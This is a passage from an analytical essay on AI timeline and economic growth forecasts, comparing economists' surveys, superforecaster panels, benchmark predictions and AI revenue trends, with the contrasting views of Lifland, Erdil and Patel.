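Karger and colleagues wanted to know how much of the variation in economists' growth forecasts comes from disagreement about AI itself. They combined the forecasts into one distribution. Drawing from it is like picking a scenario according to its probability, then an economist, then a growth rate from the range that economist considers plausible. Draws differ for four reasons, and the last column of the table converts each reason's share of the variance into a standard deviation, in percentage points of annual growth.

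| Source of variation in forecasts of 2025–2029 growth | Share of variance | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure about growth even if the scenario is known | 78.7% | 1.3 points |
| Economists expect different growth in the same scenario | 16.1% | 0.6 points |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 0.3 points |
| Economists disagree about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.1 points |

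Most of the variation is ordinary uncertainty about things like recessions, wars and elections, which affect growth whatever happens with AI. An economist who knew exactly how good AI would be in 2030 would still be unsure about growth. The two scenario rows add up to only 5.2%.

The second and fourth rows show how much economists disagree with one another, leaving out each economist's own uncertainty. About 98% of that disagreement is about growth within a scenario. Karger and colleagues conclude, contrary to Cunningham, that economists mainly disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy.

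The economists still disagree about how fast AI will progress. A quarter gave the slow scenario a probability of about 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. This disagreement hardly affects the result because they expect similar growth in every scenario. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 2.3% without rapid progress and 3.3% with it. If one gives rapid progress a 5% chance and the other 30%, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.25 points. If both expected 20% growth under rapid progress, the same disagreement would put their forecasts 4.4 points apart. The 0.3% therefore mostly reflects a shared belief that AI progress won't change growth much.

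### How the scenarios could shape the result

The decomposition has only two categories, rapid progress and everything else. Karger and colleagues asked for full ranges of outcomes only for the rapid scenario and for the overall forecast, so they had to combine slow and moderate progress. An economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress therefore count as agreeing about AI, and any resulting difference in their growth forecasts counts as a disagreement about economics. By a rough calculation, this probably explains only about two of the 16.1 percentage points, because economists expected growth to differ by only 0.6 points between the slow and moderate scenarios.

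Timing is a bigger problem because the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029. If the rapid scenario came true mainly through breakthroughs in 2029 and 2030, most of the growth they caused would come after the forecast period. The forecast for 2045 to 2049 avoids this and gives nearly the same shares, but it starts so long after 2030 that two economists who agree about AI in 2030 may disagree completely about AI in 2045. The method would also count that as a disagreement about economics.

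The label "rapid" also covers a wide range, and respondents may imagine anything from AI that only just surpasses people to something far beyond that. The scenario combines office work with robotics, and Karger and colleagues found that respondents who departed from the description usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. They argue that these departures were too consistent for the ambiguity to explain much of the variation. Even so, some respondents' growth forecasts for rapid progress are for a world with weaker robots than the scenario specifies.

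Respondents may also have found it hard to take the scenario literally. In a draft essay, *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits that he had worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people do. When he did, he concluded that things would "go bananas". One economist's change of mind is weak evidence about 69 others. The survey also showed respondents charts of past growth next to the questions, which Karger and colleagues accept may have kept forecasts too close to historical rates.

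Respondents may have had good reasons to forecast 3.5% growth. In the scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks but not all, and respondents could assume that regulation or slow adoption would hold it back. If weak links matter as much as Jones and Tonetti think, even very capable AI could produce only modest growth.

Two other results support Karger and colleagues. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-average probability had only slightly higher growth forecasts. A separate panel surveyed in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely but gave similar economic forecasts. Cunningham noticed the same pattern on Metaculus, a forecasting website whose users expected rapid AI progress but fairly flat economic trends. He suggested that smooth forecasts might hide uncertainty or disagreement about how fast AI will improve. That could be true on Metaculus, but respondents to the survey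 also had to say what they expected if progress was rapid.

Karger and colleagues measured disagreement within a group of economists, which is a narrower question than the one Cunningham raised. He was comparing published forecasts from people with very different pictures of future AI, including models in which machines do everything. The models that predict 18% or 30% growth assume AI far beyond the moderate scenario. Different assumptions about capabilities could therefore still explain much of the difference between those forecasts and Acemoglu's, even if they explain little of the disagreement among the economists surveyed.

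### When forecasters expect artificial general intelligence

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and superforecasters when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did happen, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

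The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 that people often attribute to experts assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying it by the 80% chance that it does gives only a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

The definition is also demanding. AGI has to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as a person. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional who is better than 90% of their peers on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The date therefore depends on the last occupation in which AI meets this standard. A model could do the work of most accountants, programmers and lawyers for years without qualifying if it fell short in another occupation, such as diplomacy, so AI could have large economic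 effects long before 2050.

The panel seems to expect AI to have more than a small effect before then. Nate Silver, a statistician and writer, devised a ten-level scale of technologies' impact, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 31.5%. Superforecasters had raised their expected level by an average of 0.39 since the summer of 2025, about twice as much as the experts had.

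These forecasts make it hard to read 2047 or 2050 as a dismissal of benchmark progress, especially as the same panel expected AI to keep improving quickly on METR's software tasks. Many panelists apparently expect AI to be enormously important but not to beat strong professionals in every office job soon. The question's wording also pushes the date back, because panelists had to predict when a majority of their colleagues would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after a system first met the definition.

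## Which kind of evidence has predicted better

Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet check who forecast it best. So far, forecasts can be compared only on nearer outcomes, namely model capabilities, worker and firm productivity gains, and AI revenue. People who follow benchmarks have predicted later benchmark scores fairly well. Nobody has a comparable record on productivity, and even people who expected very fast progress greatly underestimated revenue.

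### A survey of forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest survey is a useful test because its 421 participants forecast AI companies' revenue as well as benchmark scores. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

| Measure | Starting value in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
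| SWE-bench Verified, software fixes | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

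The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, though the FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. Participants who answered before the announcement guessed too low, and those who answered afterward guessed somewhat too high.

Participants overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch doubted that faulty questions had held scores down, but the flaws OpenAI found in its audit imply a practical ceiling of about 84%, below the median forecast.

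The largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Some participants expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. Others thought the tasks were hard and didn't extrapolate the earlier scores.

Revenue was almost twice the median forecast. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave participants an OpenAI figure from August 2024. But even if they had started from the true total at the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, and assumed that it would triple, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion. Some participants also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the result. About 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified contained it, compared with 58% of those for revenue, so participants were overconfident about revenue.

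Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made the same kind of mistake. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. She points out that people usually expect forecasters to do the opposite, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating how useful AI is in practice.

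### Panels that expected slower progress

Generalist forecasters have done worse on benchmarks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts on various risks. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities they gave to the AI results that later occurred.

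| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | AI experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, questions on many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Many of those questions were about things that change slowly, which suits such a rule.

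The institute's current panel, which includes AI scientists, has made similar mistakes. In late 2025 the median expert expected that in 2026 the best model would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and that the figure would be 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

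The apparent five years of progress in a few weeks came from a set of only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and a 14% score would have meant solving about two, so the 2026 and 2030 forecasts were about three problems apart. A commenter pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem and together had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore added less to what AI could do than the jump in the top score suggests.

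The time horizon is a better test because it doesn't depend on such a small set. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest task that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. METR published the Mythos figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The experts' forecast would be right only if the record rose by 18 minutes in the remaining seven months. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would reach about 12 hours by then.

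### A test that both sides pass

These errors are a good reason to distrust outsiders who expect benchmark progress to slow soon. They are weaker evidence about when AI will transform the economy, because people who agree about future scores can still disagree about what they mean.

Epoch compared survey participants who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030 with those who expected this later. The first group forecast faster progress on benchmarks, but the second was slightly more accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). In the 2022 tournament, too, accuracy on short-run questions was unrelated to people's views on long-term risks. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar (2023) noted little evidence that superforecasters' skill extended to AI or to distant events. Some of their long-range answers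 were also inconsistent. In a follow-up survey, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow more than 15% in some year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100.

Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree about how to use benchmarks. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that he extends the trend in time horizons, estimates how long a horizon AI would need to do all the coding in AI research, and then estimates how quickly automated research would lead to AI that outperforms people at everything. METR's data and this model moved his median date for such AI from the mid-2030s to about 2031.

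He also names two major weaknesses. People disagree wildly about the horizon needed to automate coding, and the shape of the trend is hard to determine. Lifland thinks the doublings should get faster, because an AI that was better than people at tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon. He starts from the benchmark, but much of the rest is judgment, including how quickly the doublings speed up, which he set partly by his own sense of how much harder a 500-year task is than a 100-year one.

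One prediction in the *AI 2027* scenario can now be checked. As Lifland recalls it, the scenario had AI speeding up progress in AI software by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026. From Anthropic's code output, Thomas Kwa calculated a factor of about 1.6 for the pace of AI progress there in the first quarter. Lifland finds the match encouraging, although Kwa's colleagues dispute his assumptions. The scenario's most important predictions are for 2027 and later.

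Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, objects that people who extend a trend must first choose which trend to extend. No benchmark measures whether AI can do all remote work, and the share of income that goes to workers is changing so slowly that extending it would give a date a century or more away. His median forecast for full automation of remote work was about 20 years. Erdil can therefore expect benchmark scores to rise as fast as Lifland expects and still have a much longer timeline.

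Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict (Patel, 2025). Epoch quotes this remark and thinks the survey largely supports it, with revenue as a possible exception. The exception is important because revenue is the survey's only measure of how much customers value AI, and it grew faster than almost anyone expected.

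### Benchmarks as an early signal

Companies usually take a while to use an ability after a model acquires it, so a benchmark should reveal the ability before its effects appear in their accounts. Another of Lifland's reasons for starting with capabilities is that AI companies could immediately use a system that automates AI research, without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it.

Programming fits this pattern. In December 2024 OpenAI's then-unreleased o3 raised the best reported score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to about 72%. AI still slowed down the experienced developers in METR's trial in the first half of 2025, but by early 2026 METR believed that it was probably speeding such developers up. Anthropic, whose models many programmers use, more than tripled its revenue in the first quarter of 2026. The benchmark scores gave some warning of these later changes, unlike the early-2025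 trial. This is only one occupation, though, and the tools built around the models improved at the same time.

A good early signal must also avoid false alarms. Models did well on written biology tests, but they didn't measurably help beginners finish laboratory work. More broadly, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026), from the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, reports that models trained to reason became much better at mathematics, logic and coding, but that this didn't suddenly enable them to book a flight or organize an event. A senior employee at an AI company told 80,000 Hours that this had lengthened his AGI timeline, because he had hoped that skills learned on easily checked tasks would carry over to others.

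Benchmarks therefore seem to give early warning mainly about work that resembles the benchmark. Many economists think the remaining gap exists because firms are slow to adopt useful abilities that models already have, in which case rising scores are a sign of gains to come. Patel calls this "cope". He argues that companies hire people all the time, and that an AI with a person's abilities would be easier to take on than a new employee because it could read all the company's messages and files in minutes. If he is right, firms hold back because models lack abilities that the benchmarks don't test, and rising scores are little help in predicting when those abilities will arrive.

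His explanation seems too simple for current models. The customer-support assistant, which used a version of GPT-3, raised output by 15%, so firms could have gained from AI years ago if they had adopted it. But his argument is strong for AI that could replace an employee, since a company would need to reorganize much less to use it.

### The record of field evidence

Field evidence measures something closer to what economists want to predict, and it helps check excessive optimism. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of public predictions about that year, found that most had overestimated how much AI would improve, though people who make bold public predictions are more likely than others to expect large improvements. Survey participants who expected public concern to surge often thought AI would disrupt the job market, which hadn't happened by the end of 2025.

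Economists who expected AI to spread slowly have been right so far. In Denmark, chatbots had no detectable effect on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch. American productivity growth has picked up a little, but researchers can't confidently attribute the change to AI.

More specific forecasts have done less well. For example, economists expected AI to save the developers in METR's study 39% of their time, but it slowed them down.

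Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% covers the ten years to about 2034, so it is too early to judge. The first signs suggest that it will prove too low. American finance chiefs' survey answers implied gains of 0.4% to 0.8% in 2025 alone. The finance chiefs may have exaggerated. Their figures also measure output per worker, which rises when firms buy more equipment, and Acemoglu's measure excludes that effect. But even if only a third of the implied gain were real, gains at that rate would reach his total for the decade in three or four years.

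### Assisting a worker and replacing one

Most trials measure how much faster people work with AI. Transformative AI would probably do much of the work without people, so a small speedup from AI assistance doesn't necessarily mean that transformative AI is far away.

The table compares checking every AI answer with checking none, again for a one-hour task on which a person spends 15 minutes checking the answer and redoes the work if it is wrong. It assumes that an error nobody catches takes ten hours to fix, and it leaves out the cost of running the AI.

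| Chance that the AI is right | Average time if a person checks every answer | Average time lost to errors if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39 minutes | 240 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 95% | 18 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 99% | 16 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99.9% | 15 minutes | Less than 1 minute |

A worker who checks the AI's output can never become more than four times as fast, however good the AI gets. A trial of such workers would show only a small improvement between 95% and 99% accuracy. But at about 97% it becomes worthwhile to stop checking, and after that the time per task can fall almost to zero. A researcher who extrapolated from trials of assisted workers would miss this change.

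Skeptics can cite the same table, because it shows how reliable AI has to be before people can let it work unsupervised. METR usually reports time horizons at 50% or 80% success. Under the simplest version of METR's curve, a model with a four-hour horizon at 50% would reach 97% only on tasks of about seven minutes. To be that reliable on one-hour tasks, a model would need a 50% horizon of about 35 hours.

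How serious an obstacle this is depends on the trend. Going from four hours to 35 takes about three doublings, which is about a year if each takes four months. If an uncaught error cost 100 hours instead of ten, the model would need to be right about 99.75% of the time, which would take a little over two years. On these assumptions, the need for reliability would delay automation, but not by decades. But the curve comes from clearly specified software tasks, and nobody knows whether success on messier work rises at the same rate.

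Patel thinks that it won't until AI can learn on the job. He described a dinner where a biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was really a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for this. Patel objected that slides differ between laboratories and her next task would be different again, so nobody would train a new model for each, whereas people learn such things on the job. He expects AI to take another five to ten years to do this as well as people do. His view is based partly on experience. He reported on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) website that he had spent more than 100 hours building small AI tools for his show, and he rated the results five out of ten.

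Erdil also sees computing power as a constraint, estimating that automating all remote work would require about as much computing as all human brains perform. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per brain, this comes to roughly 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second, about 2,000 times the capacity of all Nvidia's data center chips at the end of 2024. He projects that in 20 years the world could afford about ten times the required amount, and thinks AI work will probably overtake human work in economic importance around then. The brain estimate is very uncertain, and a tenfold error in it would move the date by about four and a half years at his projected growth rate. His assumption that AI will need as much computing as a brain for each job may also be wrong, since computers need far less for many tasks.

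The most relevant field evidence on automation comes from AI working alone. On the Remote Labor Index, the share of freelance projects that AI could complete rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in nine months. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents run simulated vending machines, organize live events and manage a real café and shop. It lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence. These experiments test automation much more directly than trials of workers with chatbots, but there are still too few of them to support a reliable trend.

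### Revenue as a third indicator

Revenue avoids some weaknesses of both benchmarks and trials. Customers spend their own money on AI, and revenue figures are much more recent than most field studies. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in a year. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first three months of 2026.

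In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) argues that people who prefer solid evidence to speculation should take this growth seriously. Very long timelines now require it to slow dramatically, and he thinks anyone who predicts such a slowdown has to justify it. In a comment on his essay, Josh You cited a report that Anthropic was approaching $45 billion by early May, and mentioned an analysis from late 2025 that had assumed AI companies' growth would slow as they became larger, as it does at other software companies. Anthropic's growth accelerated instead.

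Erdil also considers revenue the most reliable trend, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. He estimates that full automation of remote work would correspond to about $20 trillion of revenue a year, roughly what people worldwide earn in jobs they could do from home. When he extended the growth of Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, he got a date seven to eight years away. He then allowed for a slowdown, because internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after adjusting for inflation.

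OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were earning $30.4 billion at the end of 2025. Whether that meets his threshold depends almost entirely on the assumed slowdown.

| Illustrative growth after 2025 | Revenue in August 2026 | Year it reaches $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at 2025's rate, 4.8 times a year | $87 billion | 2030 |
| Doubles every year | $48 billion | 2035 |
| Starts at 2025's rate, but each doubling takes 1.43 times as long as the last | $78 billion | 2054 |

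The last row uses Erdil's assumption that the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. OpenAI's August figure and Anthropic's reported May figure add up to about $85 billion, excluding xAI. That total is far above the second row but fits the first and third about equally well, although those two rows reach $20 trillion 24 years apart. Revenue has so far grown faster than a cautious forecaster would have expected, but that still isn't enough to tell whether Lifland or Erdil is right.

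Patel made a more modest forecast, that AI companies would earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all office work. At the current pace, they would reach that revenue well before 2030. He also wrote that their revenue was four orders of magnitude below what office workers earn, but the gap was closer to three, since $30 billion is about a thousandth of $30 trillion.

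Yarrow Bouchard, another commenter on Schubert's essay, objects that people shouldn't extend a trend without explaining its cause. The growth could come from an investment bubble, or from narrow uses that are valuable but will never add up to a general replacement for workers. Schubert replies that a bubble is more likely to inflate share prices than customers' spending on a product they use every day. That is reasonable for established users, but some companies may be paying for experiments they will later abandon. He doesn't address the possibility that the growth comes from narrow uses, which is the more serious one.

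Revenue can also grow because companies sell more computing, even if each unit becomes no more valuable. Erdil calculated in April 2025 that the industry earned about $10,000 a year for each top-end chip and that this figure hadn't risen since ChatGPT came out, despite much better models. Revenue growth in those years may therefore reflect the supply of chips as much as what the models could do.

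Prices create the opposite problem. If competing companies sold AI labor for a tenth of what people earn, AI could do all remote work for $2 trillion a year, and Erdil's threshold would be ten times too high. Total revenue also counts different uses equally. One firm might spend $200 a month on an assistant that helps a programmer, and another might spend the same on an agent that answers customers in place of a person.
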